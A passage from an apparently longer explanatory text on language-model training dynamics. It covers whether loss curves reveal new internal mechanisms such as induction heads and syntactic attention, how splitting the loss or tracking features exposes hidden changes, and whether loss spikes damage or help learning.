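Copying helps more later in a text, when there is more to copy from. Olsson and colleagues measured this benefit, a form of in-context learning, by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens (1 to 3 billion in their small models), while induction heads were forming, the gap grew to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training.

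The training loss also had what they call a "bump" at this point, meaning a stretch in which the loss falls more steeply than before or after. Everywhere else, the curve only became flatter as training went on.

This bend is far more gradual than a loss spike. The small models trained on about 1 million tokens per step, so a window of 2 billion tokens covers about 2,000 steps. If the new mechanism lowered the average loss by as much as the gap grew, about 0.25 nats, the loss would fall by only about 0.0001 nats per step. The bend is visible because the change lasts so long and affects so many tokens.

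The losses on individual tokens fit the explanation. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed the earlier uses of "Mrs". A general improvement in learning would not explain this new mistake.

### Is the induction head the cause?

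An induction head normally needs information from an earlier layer, so a model with one layer can't form one. Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer models as a control. These models' loss curves had no bump, and their in-context learning never developed much. Warmup in the small models ended at 1.5 billion tokens, inside the window, but the learning-rate schedule is unlikely to explain the bump because the one-layer models had the same warmup.

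One-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j−1)

Each head learns its own mixing weight s, between 0 and 1. The key at "Brandvold" now contains part of the key for the preceding token, "Ilse", so a head searching for "Ilse" can find "Brandvold" without help from an earlier layer. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training than usual.

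*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model relies on it at that point. This experiment instead changes when the head can form, which tests whether its formation produces the ability. The test isn't perfectly specific, because smeared keys could help any mechanism that needs to know the previous token.

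Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from saved copies of their small models, more than 50,000 times. In models made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, removing the heads still reduced in-context learning. But this is weaker evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning in those models, because attention and feed-forward layers can work together.

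For larger models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, the evidence is correlational. The same changes appear together, but Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from these models, and they had at most 15 snapshots of each. Most snapshots were taken at double the step number of the previous one. In the models with a constant batch size, the snapshots nearest the window were at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside it. Some other change could also have caused all of these changes at once. For example, the model may have learned at this point to combine information across layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

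One of the small models also had a loss spike. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of that model and scores for its attention heads, but they list the spike among their unexplained observations.

The loss drops more sharply when the whole task depends on copying. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small network to choose the correct one of two labels in its input. The network first learned to guess between the two, which gives a loss of about 0.69 nats, and then the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the behaviour of a small transformer to 19 quantities. Three of them, which together make up an induction head, grew as the loss dropped. Training only those three gave nearly the same result, slightly faster. Copying helps predict only some of the tokens in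 ordinary text, so the formation of induction heads there produces a bend in the loss curve rather than a fall to near zero.

### Grammar in BERT

The second case comes from BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides rather than predicting the next token. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how BERT learns "syntactic attention structure", in which some heads attend to grammatically related words. If a sentence describes a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend from "nests" to "ugly" and another from "nests" to "builds". The team measured this by how often the word that received the most attention was the one a grammatical analysis would pick.

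In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of the drop and then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Later in the drop, the model improved on BLiMP, a test that pairs correct sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" with incorrect ones such as "These patients do respect himself".

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues then tested whether the attention pattern mattered by adding a term to the training loss:

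total loss = training loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative one promotes it. The table gives the loss without the added term, averaged over three runs.

| Treatment | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
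| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |

Suppression prevented the sudden rise in syntactic attention and the jump in grammatical ability that normally followed it. The loss also stayed more than 0.2 nats higher than in normal training. This is good evidence that BERT needs syntactic attention, or something closely tied to it, to learn grammar in the usual way.

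The link to the loss is less simple, because promoting syntactic attention raised the loss even more than suppressing it did. Related words are often close together, so suppressing attention between them probably also discourages attention to nearby text in general as a side effect.

The suppressed models' loss curves also bent, at about step 6,000. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues link this bend to an alternative strategy that uses more distant context. A bend in BERT's loss therefore doesn't have to come from syntactic attention, and an engineer could not tell from the curve alone which strategy had formed.

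The researchers also checked whether the normal transition looked abrupt only because the optimizer was taking larger steps at the time. It was still abrupt when they plotted it against the distance the weights had travelled. Five independent BERT runs from another project were consistent with their results but had too few checkpoints to show the sudden rise. The researchers acknowledge that such transitions might disappear with a better architecture or better optimizer settings.

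### What larger open models add

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that induction heads form early in larger open models, but they identify them from attention patterns, not from the loss. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters and also analysed Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 7 billion. The number of steps before induction heads begin to form was roughly

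steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 1,024-token sequences, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and 780 for a batch of 512. Larger batches bring the change forward in steps but delay it in tokens, from about 46 million to 410 million in this example. Model size made no significant difference.

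*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints from each of three models that use about 1 billion parameters per token. It counted a head as an induction head if the head's attention to the correct earlier token was at least 50 times its attention to the others. Pythia 1B had at least three such heads by 6 billion tokens and OLMo 1B by 23 billion. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, already had them at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. All three models had these heads within about the first 2% of training.

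The two studies seem to disagree about OLMo. Aoyama and colleagues left it out because they put its first checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, which is probably after the change. Xu did not find three strong heads until 23 billion tokens. Their definitions may explain this, since Aoyama and colleagues look for the first rise in the attention score, while Xu waits until a head passes a high threshold.

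*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) also defines its early transition by attention patterns, using both induction heads and syntactic attention. These newer studies therefore add evidence about when the mechanisms form, but not that their formation bends the loss curve. Among these studies, the largest model with evidence of the bend is still the 13-billion-parameter model of Olsson and colleagues. In their large models, the change came perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training.

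*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that language models of different sizes typically also show an early bend in the other direction, where the loss abruptly starts improving more slowly. When both axes are logarithmic, the curve looks like straight segments joined at a corner. This corner shows that learning has changed pace, but not that an attention head has formed.

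*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) finds that in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, the loss stays level before it drops. During this plateau, the models repeat themselves and their internal vectors for different tokens become nearly identical. Early checkpoints of Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 show the same patterns, and their outputs often consist of one repeated token, such as a line break. This suggests that large models pass through a similar state, but it doesn't show that their total loss then drops suddenly.

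An abrupt change can also come later in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, at 45 checkpoints of one OLMo-2 run. The model had about 100 until 2 trillion tokens, and then the number rose sharply to between 300 and 449. The evidence for this change comes from the head count, not the loss curve.

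### Has an operational log recorded such a change?

The closest example is the "grokking moment" in Bekman's *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*. The loss fell by 1.5 nats within about 60 steps, which means the model's typical probability for the correct token rose from 1.8% to 8.2%. This happened during a performance test, not a production run, and Bekman did not identify a mechanism. An induction head may have contributed, but the drop was about six times the gain that Olsson and colleagues associate with such heads. Bekman adds that such dramatic improvements don't normally appear with much larger batches.

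The published accounts of OPT, BLOOM, Marin 32B and K2-Horizon described earlier attribute changes in the loss curve to data, learning rates, arithmetic or faulty hardware. None identifies a new mechanism inside the model as it formed.

In a large run, such a change would be easy to miss. For the K2-Horizon flagship, with 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens per batch, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts the first induction heads at about step 100 of 450,000. This estimate is rough, because the flagship's batches were about 16 times as large as any they studied. The formula also predicts about 0.4 billion tokens for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, where the change came at 1 to 3 billion. But even if the heads took eight times as long as predicted, until step 800, the flagship would still be in its 4,500-step warmup, when the loss is falling quickly. The team saved a checkpoint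 only every 250 steps, so the heads might also have formed before the first one.

Instability can produce an abrupt change later in a run. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues analysed only the first 300,000 steps of BERT's training because longer runs often became unstable and needed restarts or a change in numerical precision. They write that these interventions "force artificial phase transitions late in training". If a model's attention changed suddenly after a restart, an engineer would first have to rule out the restart as the cause.

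## Which changes does the total loss hide?

Induction heads bend the loss curve because copying improves many predictions at once. Most mechanisms probably help with far fewer tokens. If a new mechanism lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on one token in every 1,000, the probability of the correct token at those positions rises by 65%, for example from 20% to 33%, but the average loss falls by only 0.0005 nats.

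### Small effects in a noisy average

The loss also varies from step to step because each batch contains different text. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats and are independent of each other, the average over a batch of four million tokens has a standard error of

2.5 / √4,000,000 = 0.00125 nats.

The improvement is less than half of that, so nobody could see it by comparing two steps.

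Averaging over 100 steps reduces the standard error to 0.000125 nats. The difference between the averages for the 100 steps before the change and the 100 steps after it has a standard error of about 0.00018 nats, and the improvement is 2.8 times that. This might be enough to detect the improvement if an engineer already knew when the mechanism formed. Searching a run of 450,000 steps, however, would mean comparing about 4,500 pairs of neighbouring averages, and chance alone would produce about ten drops of this size.

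In practice, a difficult document raises the loss on most of its tokens, so a batch carries less information than the same number of independent tokens would. For the K2-Horizon flagship, with 33.6 million tokens per batch, the loss would fluctuate by about 0.0004 nats if tokens were independent. The spike score in the earlier worked example implies fluctuations of about 0.012 nats, or 28 times as much. An average correlation of about 0.1 between tokens in the same sequence would explain the gap, though changes in the weights may also contribute.

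Longer averages reduce this noise, but the loss also declines gradually over the averaging period, which makes small changes harder to detect. The flagship's loss fell by about 0.03 nats over the last 190,000 steps of pretraining. The table shows how this affects the detection of a 0.0005-nat improvement.

| Steps averaged on each side | Noise, independent tokens, 4 million per batch | Noise, flagship | Decline from the trend, flagship |
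|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0018 | 0.017 | 0.0000002 |
| 100 | 0.00018 | 0.0017 | 0.00002 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 |

When the loss is averaged over 100 steps, the flagship's noise is more than three times the improvement. Averaging over 10,000 steps makes the noise small enough, but the trend is then three times the improvement. An engineer can fit the trend and subtract it, but a mechanism that forms over 10,000 steps would look like part of the trend. The averages also can't span changes in the data mixture. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports that such changes made the loss jump several times in an otherwise stable run of a small Hindi model.

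The same improvement is easy to see in the average loss on just the tokens it affects. A batch of four million tokens contains 4,000 of them. If their losses are independent, that average has a standard error of 0.04 nats, so a drop of 0.5 nats is more than 12 standard errors.

### Splitting the loss by token and by direction

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) look for such tokens without knowing in advance what they have in common. They record each token's loss separately and group tokens whose losses change at the same time. They also split each token's change in loss by the direction the weights moved, because one token may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times.

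A direction here is a particular combination of changes to all the weights. Between two nearby checkpoints, its contribution to a token's loss is roughly

(slope of the token's loss in that direction) × (distance the weights moved in that direction),

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose a token's loss has slopes of −3 and −1 in two directions, and the weights move by 0.1 in the first and −0.3 in the second. The contributions are −0.3 and +0.3 nats. The token's loss stays the same, although both movements mattered.

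The researchers picked directions in which the loss curved most strongly, adding a new one at regular intervals during training. For each direction, they added up the contributions over time to get a curve for each token, then grouped similar curves with a clustering algorithm.

Their first test was a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 247 + 135, for example, it has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries, which made up at most 51% of any group. When the researchers also split the loss by direction, one group was 97% carries. In 35.5% of these groups, the sharpest turn in the curve came after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves had its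 sharpest turn that late.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it groups the tokens once per direction, which gives it many chances to find a group of carries. Even randomly chosen directions gave a group with 90% carries, but only 3% of their groups had a late breakthrough, so finding those groups depended on the choice of directions.

The second model had 40 million parameters and trained on English Wikipedia. Of 26 directions, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. This group's loss changed suddenly along one direction, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. Along another direction, the loss for one group rose when the loss for another fell, though the falls were generally larger. One of these two groups contained noun phrases that rename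 the noun before them, as in "Oslo, the capital of Norway", and the other contained similar-looking phrases such as items in a list.

Many sudden improvements at different times can add up to a smooth loss curve. If 1,000 mechanisms each lowered the average loss by 0.0005 nats at random times over 450,000 steps, a new one would form about every 450 steps. The total loss would show only a steady decline of 0.5 nats.

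It is less certain that each of these breakthroughs reflects a new mechanism. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not look for the attention heads or other components behind their groups, and a jump along one direction can depend on how the researchers chose that direction. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, so it would be hard to use on a large model.

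### A mechanism that grew while the loss was flat

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a mechanism that formed while the loss hardly changed. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (100 + 50 gives 37). The model trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly became accurate on the others too, which is grokking in the original sense.

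The team worked out how the finished model adds. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, adds the angles, and builds the logit of each possible answer c from terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. The model uses five values of k because a single value can't clearly separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1, but with k = 35 it scores −0.99.

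Knowing this, the team could measure the mechanism at earlier checkpoints with two losses. The restricted loss keeps only the terms with the five values of k, so it measures how well the mechanism works by itself. The excluded loss removes those terms and measures how well the model handles the training pairs without the mechanism.

In the first 1,400 passes, the model memorized the training pairs and its training loss fell. From then until about pass 9,400, the training loss and the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the model was gradually switching from memory to the new mechanism. The loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, after the mechanism had formed, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution.

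These measures depend on knowing the finished mechanism, so nobody could have used them during the original run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as typical of such measures. Nanda and colleagues also say they could not predict when the jump would come.

The model in this experiment had already fitted its training pairs almost perfectly, so a better mechanism could lower the training loss only slightly. In language-model pretraining, by contrast, the loss stays well above zero and much of the text is new to the model.

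*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) shows that learning can continue at a nearly flat loss even when that loss is above zero. The researchers trained 20 small networks to add modulo 31 and examined a stretch of 7,500 updates chosen in advance. Throughout it, every network got all its training pairs right, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. But its accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90%. The features needed for this were in place earlier. A separate output layer, fitted to those features using only the training pairs, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did.

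This is possible because the training loss depends only on the probabilities of the correct answers, and different internal features can produce the same average. But "flat" overstates how steady the loss was. An 8% change in a loss of 0.89 is 0.07 nats, and a sudden rise of that size would count as a spike under the K2 Team's score. The optimizer was also unusual. Its steps stay the same length however small the gradient becomes, so the weights keep moving when an ordinary optimizer might slow down.

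### Stages in the shape of the loss landscape

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for changes without first working out a mechanism. They used the local learning coefficient, λ, to measure degeneracy, which is greater when the weights can vary in more ways without raising the loss. Around a minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

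For a single weight w with a loss of w², the loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This range has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Both losses are zero at w = 0, so their values there don't show that w⁴ is flatter around the minimum, but its smaller λ does. In a real network, the researchers estimated λ by letting the weights move randomly near a checkpoint and measuring the average rise in loss.

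Their language model had two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages at the points where λ briefly levelled off, then checked what had changed during each stage.

| Steps | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learned which token usually follows another |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
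| 6,500 to 8,500 | Formed heads that attend to the previous token, while λ fell |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Formed induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The parts of the induction mechanism began to connect during the second stage, before the researchers could measure any related change in attention patterns or outputs. The loss depends only on the outputs, so it could not have shown these early connections.

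A second transformer, with 50,000 parameters, learned to fit a linear function to examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many of the learned scales in its last normalization layer went to zero, and λ fell. A loss averaged over mostly typical inputs would have fallen too, hiding the decline on large ones.

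Hoogland and colleagues write that λ can reveal "developments invisible in the loss". Not all of their stages were invisible, since Olsson and colleagues found that the ordinary loss curve of similar two-layer models bends when induction heads form. The match between stages and mechanisms is only suggestive, because Hoogland and colleagues tried a range of measures to find something that changed in each stage. Even when λ changes, researchers still have to find out what happened inside the model.

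Other internal signals have the same limitation. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) found that the distribution of attention weights in several Pythia models changed shape at about step 20,000 of 140,000. Several other quantities changed course around the same time, and Conjecture suspected that the learning-rate schedule might explain some of this. *Feature Lottery* (2026) used an internal signal to distinguish two training runs of a vision model after 25 steps, one healthy and one with very small batches. Their losses at that point differed by 0.060, which was within normal variation, but the experiment used only one run of each kind.

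### Following features in larger models

Since 2025, researchers have followed individual features through the training of models with around a billion parameters. A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that corresponds to something recognizable, such as plural nouns. Researchers can find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a long list. The list learned from one checkpoint may not fit another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied the output layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and found that an autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one shared list for several checkpoints.

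*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) used crosscoders to find when features form. Most began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones appeared later.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied crosscoders to versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about 1 billion parameters. They studied how the models learn to choose "the keys are" over "the keys is". They estimated how much this choice depended on each feature at three checkpoints.

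Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% at 128 million training tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed stable until 286 billion, but the features behind it kept changing. One feature, which responds to compound nouns, had practically all of its measured effect at 4 billion tokens and almost none at 1 billion or 286 billion. Another, which responds to prepositions, had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. OLMo's accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but its internal vectors continued to change up to 3 trillion.

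This suggests that a model can replace parts of a mechanism without changing its performance on a task. But the total loss can keep falling while accuracy on one task stays the same, and three checkpoints can't show whether a replacement was sudden. A crosscoder may also miss small mechanisms. Replacing the models' vectors with the crosscoders' approximations usually raised the loss by less than 0.2 nats, but 0.2 nats is 400 times the improvement in the first example.

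A feature can also change direction while keeping its meaning. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) finds that directions continue to drift after features have formed, and settle only late in training. A difference between two checkpoints therefore does not always indicate a new mechanism.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) asked whether an internal signal appears before a model has clearly learned a concept. They followed 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and names, through 19 checkpoints of Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they measured how much of the loss gradient lay in the directions that encode a concept, compared with a control. They also tested how well a simple classifier or regression could read the concept from the model's vectors.

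For 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger one, the gradient measure first peaked before these readings improved fastest. In a separate test of subject–verb agreement, the measure peaked at about step 360, while the smaller model's score on a grammar test rose fastest at about step 1,400. But when the researchers instead used the point at which half of the signal had accumulated, the measure came first for only four of the 12 concepts in each model. They also warn that the measure doesn't show whether a model uses a concept.

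### Must a useful mechanism lower the loss?

Better measurements of the loss would reveal some of the changes that the total hides, because a mechanism that helps a model predict text must lower the loss on some tokens. Kangaslahti and colleagues, for example, found the carrying skill by splitting up the loss, without examining any attention heads.

The total loss is a much weaker guide because small effects disappear in it and improvements on some tokens can cancel out harm to others. If a new mechanism lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on 1% of tokens and raises it by 0.25 nats on another 2%, the average doesn't change. Copying did this kind of harm when it made Olsson and colleagues' models worse at predicting "Potter". Further training may undo the harm, but the total then improves after the mechanism has formed.

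Splitting the loss by token doesn't show that one mechanism has replaced another if the predictions stay the same. Suppose a model has memorized that "Brandvold" often follows "Ilse" and gives it a probability of 50%. Later, an induction head takes over and gives the same 50%, so the loss on that token doesn't change. Only a different test, such as a passage that repeats an invented name, would show that the model now copies names from earlier in the text.

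Weight decay can drive such a replacement because it favours smaller weights even when they do not lower the loss. Nanda and colleagues explain the switch in their model this way. An exact tie in loss is probably rare in pretraining, since an induction head would also help with unfamiliar names elsewhere. But the improvement on those names might again be too small to see in the average loss.

A clear drop in the loss doesn't identify its cause, since BERT's loss dropped whether or not the model had syntactic attention. The loss also can't reveal mechanisms that don't yet improve predictions, such as the early connections in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, which had no measurable effect on the output.

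## Does a spike change what the model has learned?

A model's internal computations can change while its total loss stays the same, so a recovered loss doesn't show that a spike left the model unchanged, though teams usually stop worrying at that point. The spike may have been harmless, done lasting damage, or even helped the model learn. There is some evidence for each view, but most of it comes from different kinds of network. The question matters only for spikes that stay in the final model's history, such as the 154 on the accepted trajectory of the *K2-Horizon* flagship, because a rollback undoes any changes a spike made to the weights.

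### When the loss recovers

*BioMatrix* directly checks whether loss spikes leave hidden damage. Its developers further trained two Qwen3 language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 304 billion tokens of text, molecules and proteins. Both loss curves spiked several times, mostly in the early and middle part of training, and recovered each time without intervention. The team tested checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data. The validation losses were "essentially comparable", and later checkpoints continued to improve. The team concludes that the spikes were local disturbances in the optimization and did not degrade the model's representations.

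The check is good evidence that the spikes did no large, lasting harm to the models' predictions, but much weaker evidence about their representations, which the team did not examine. If a spike broke the attention head that copies names and another head took over before the next checkpoint, the validation loss would be the same.

The comparison also lacks a run without the spike. The later checkpoint had more training, so it should have been slightly better than the earlier one. If the two were equal, the model may have lost some progress because of the spike. Both models started from finished language models, so basic mechanisms such as induction heads had probably formed long before the spike. A spike that occurs while such a mechanism is still forming might have a different effect.

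### When the model ends up worse

Some runs never return to the loss they had before a spike. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, settled at a higher loss after one spike. If the loss stays higher on the same mixture of text, the model has become worse at predicting that text, so something in the model must have changed.

The loss can rise even if the mechanisms the model has learned still work. Suppose that in some context one token follows 80% of the time and another 20%, and the model assigns them exactly these probabilities. Its average loss there is 0.50 nats. If a bad update doubles all the output logits, the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and the loss rises to 0.62. The model still ranks the tokens correctly and may have reached that ranking in the same way as before. But further training should correct such overconfidence fairly quickly, so a loss that stays high for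 thousands of steps more likely reflects a deeper change.

The 50 training runs in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) allow a comparison between models that spiked and models that did not. The runs cover Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with one original run and nine new ones per size. Each new run used a different random seed, which determined the starting weights and the make-up of the batches, while the other settings stayed the same. Only two runs had a final accuracy on any of four tests that was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were of 410-million-parameter models, and they were also the only two runs with loss spikes.

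This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If spikes were unrelated to final accuracy, the chance that the two spiking runs would also be the two outliers would be 1 in 1,225 among all fifty runs, or 1 in 45 among the ten largest models. But an earlier problem could have caused both the spikes and the poor results.

An analysis of the weights gives some support to the idea of an earlier problem. The researchers calculated summary statistics of each checkpoint's weights, such as their norms and the spread of the weight matrices' singular values (how strongly each matrix stretches vectors in different directions). They then used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs went through the states in order, from 0 to 4. The two outliers entered state 2 too early, then skipped state 3 and jumped to state 4 as the singular values became more spread out. They later fell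 back to an earlier state as this spread collapsed, and their accuracy dropped sharply at the same time.

The outliers' weights had departed from the usual path long before their accuracy was affected. If the departure came before the spikes too, the spikes were probably symptoms of a problem already developing. The departure would not have been a useful warning, however, because the sequence of states predicted final accuracy reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

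These states describe the size and shape of the weights, not what the model computes with them. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that linking the states to circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) may require experiments that intervene in training. A simpler first step would be to check whether induction heads survived the collapse in the two outlier runs. In Pythia models, these heads form at around step 1,000, before the collapse, and researchers could look for them in the 154 public checkpoints from each run.

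### Catapults and better features

In small networks, spikes can accompany better learning. In *Catapults in SGD*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) study "catapults", which are spikes that begin when the learning rate exceeds the stability threshold and end when the weights reach a flatter region, as in the two-weight model described earlier.

In one experiment, researchers trained a five-layer network on 128 images with a learning rate of 6, well above the threshold of 3.6. They split the network's error on these images into patterns and identified the five that respond most strongly to a weight update. The loss from these five patterns spiked, while the loss from all the others kept falling almost steadily. The spike affected only a small part of what the network was learning, which explains why the loss can return so quickly to its old level.

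Zhu and colleagues also tested whether catapults improve the network's features. If the correct answer depends on only 2 of 100 inputs, the output of a network with good features changes with those 2 and not with the other 98. They measured how the network's output responds to small changes in its inputs and compared this with the response of the true function. Smaller batches produced more catapults, and on an artificial dataset they also gave better features and a lower test loss.

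| Batch size | Test loss | Match with the true features |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (all the data) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The table alone can't show that catapults caused the improvement, because smaller batches also make the gradients noisier. Another set of experiments avoids this problem by using all the data at every step and triggering catapults with repeated increases in the learning rate. Test performance improved as the number of catapults increased. But the learning rate also rose, which might help even without a spike.

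It's also unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Zhu and colleagues used squared error instead of the usual language-model loss, and they trained their networks repeatedly on the same small datasets. Such networks can fit their training data well but do badly on new data, so better features can help a lot. In pretraining, most of the text is new to the model, so there is a smaller gap between performance on training data and on new data for better features to reduce.

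### Slingshots

Spikes and sudden learning are more closely linked in experiments on grokking, where small networks become accurate on unseen examples long after memorizing the training set. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) found that networks trained with Adam for a very long time repeatedly cycle between stable and unstable training, in which the last layer's weights grow and the loss then spikes. Without weight decay or similar restraints, grokking almost always began at one of these "slingshots". *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an especially clear example, a network that learned division modulo 97. Its test accuracy stepped up with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps.

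Liu and colleagues trace the spikes to a rounding error in the gradient of the loss, as does *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026). In Barron and colleagues' example, the correct answer has a logit of 9 and two wrong answers each have a logit of −9. After the software subtracts the largest logit, the exponentials are 1, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Their sum is 1.00000003, which fp32 rounds to 1. The correct answer therefore gets a probability of exactly 1 and a gradient of 0 instead of −3 × 10⁻⁸. The wrong answers keep their gradients of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ each, because fp32 can represent numbers that small when it doesn't have to add them to 1.

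In fp32, this happens once the correct logit is about 16.6 above the others combined. When the network is this confident about all its training examples, the gradients nearly vanish and Adam's second-moment estimate shrinks with them. Eventually a few examples fall back below the limit, and the missing gradient suddenly returns. Liu and colleagues estimate that it jumps from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Adam divides by an estimate that is still very small, so the weights move by about 4 × 10⁻⁴ in one step, about forty times more than before. Afterwards, the network's predictions are almost random.

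Both teams tested this explanation by removing the rounding error. Liu and colleagues calculated only the loss in a 64-bit format, leaving the weights in fp32, and the spikes disappeared. Barron and colleagues kept fp32 but rewrote the formula so that the correct answer's gradient is minus the sum of the others, which also removed the spikes.

### Did the slingshots help?

Barron and colleagues found that networks learned faster without the spikes, which suggests that the spikes themselves were not useful. With weight decay, networks learning addition modulo 31 grokked faster without the spikes in all five runs, and ended with an average test accuracy of 100% instead of 94%. Without weight decay, the difference was larger. A network learning a² + b² modulo 97 had reached a test accuracy of 61% when a spike at about step 1,250 cut it to 23%. With the corrected formula, the network followed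 the same path up to that point and then continued to 85%.

In other experiments, test accuracy rose with the spikes. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) suggests that the rounding error stops the network from learning and that a spike lets learning resume. Barron and colleagues suggest that in networks that normalize the last layer's input and use no weight decay, each spike makes the weights larger, so later updates change them relatively less, as they would with a lower learning rate. In both explanations, the spike makes up for a flaw in the training setup that would be better fixed directly. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* also cites Nanda and colleagues' finding that networks can grok without slingshots.

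However, removing the spikes is not enough by itself. Liu and colleagues also prevented them by subtracting the average gradient from every logit's gradient, so that the gradients sum to zero again. But with 31 possible answers, this restores only about 3% of the correct answer's missing gradient. When Barron and colleagues tried this method with a very small ε in Adam, the networks had no slingshots but reached a test accuracy of only 49%.

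### From a rounding error to a lost ability

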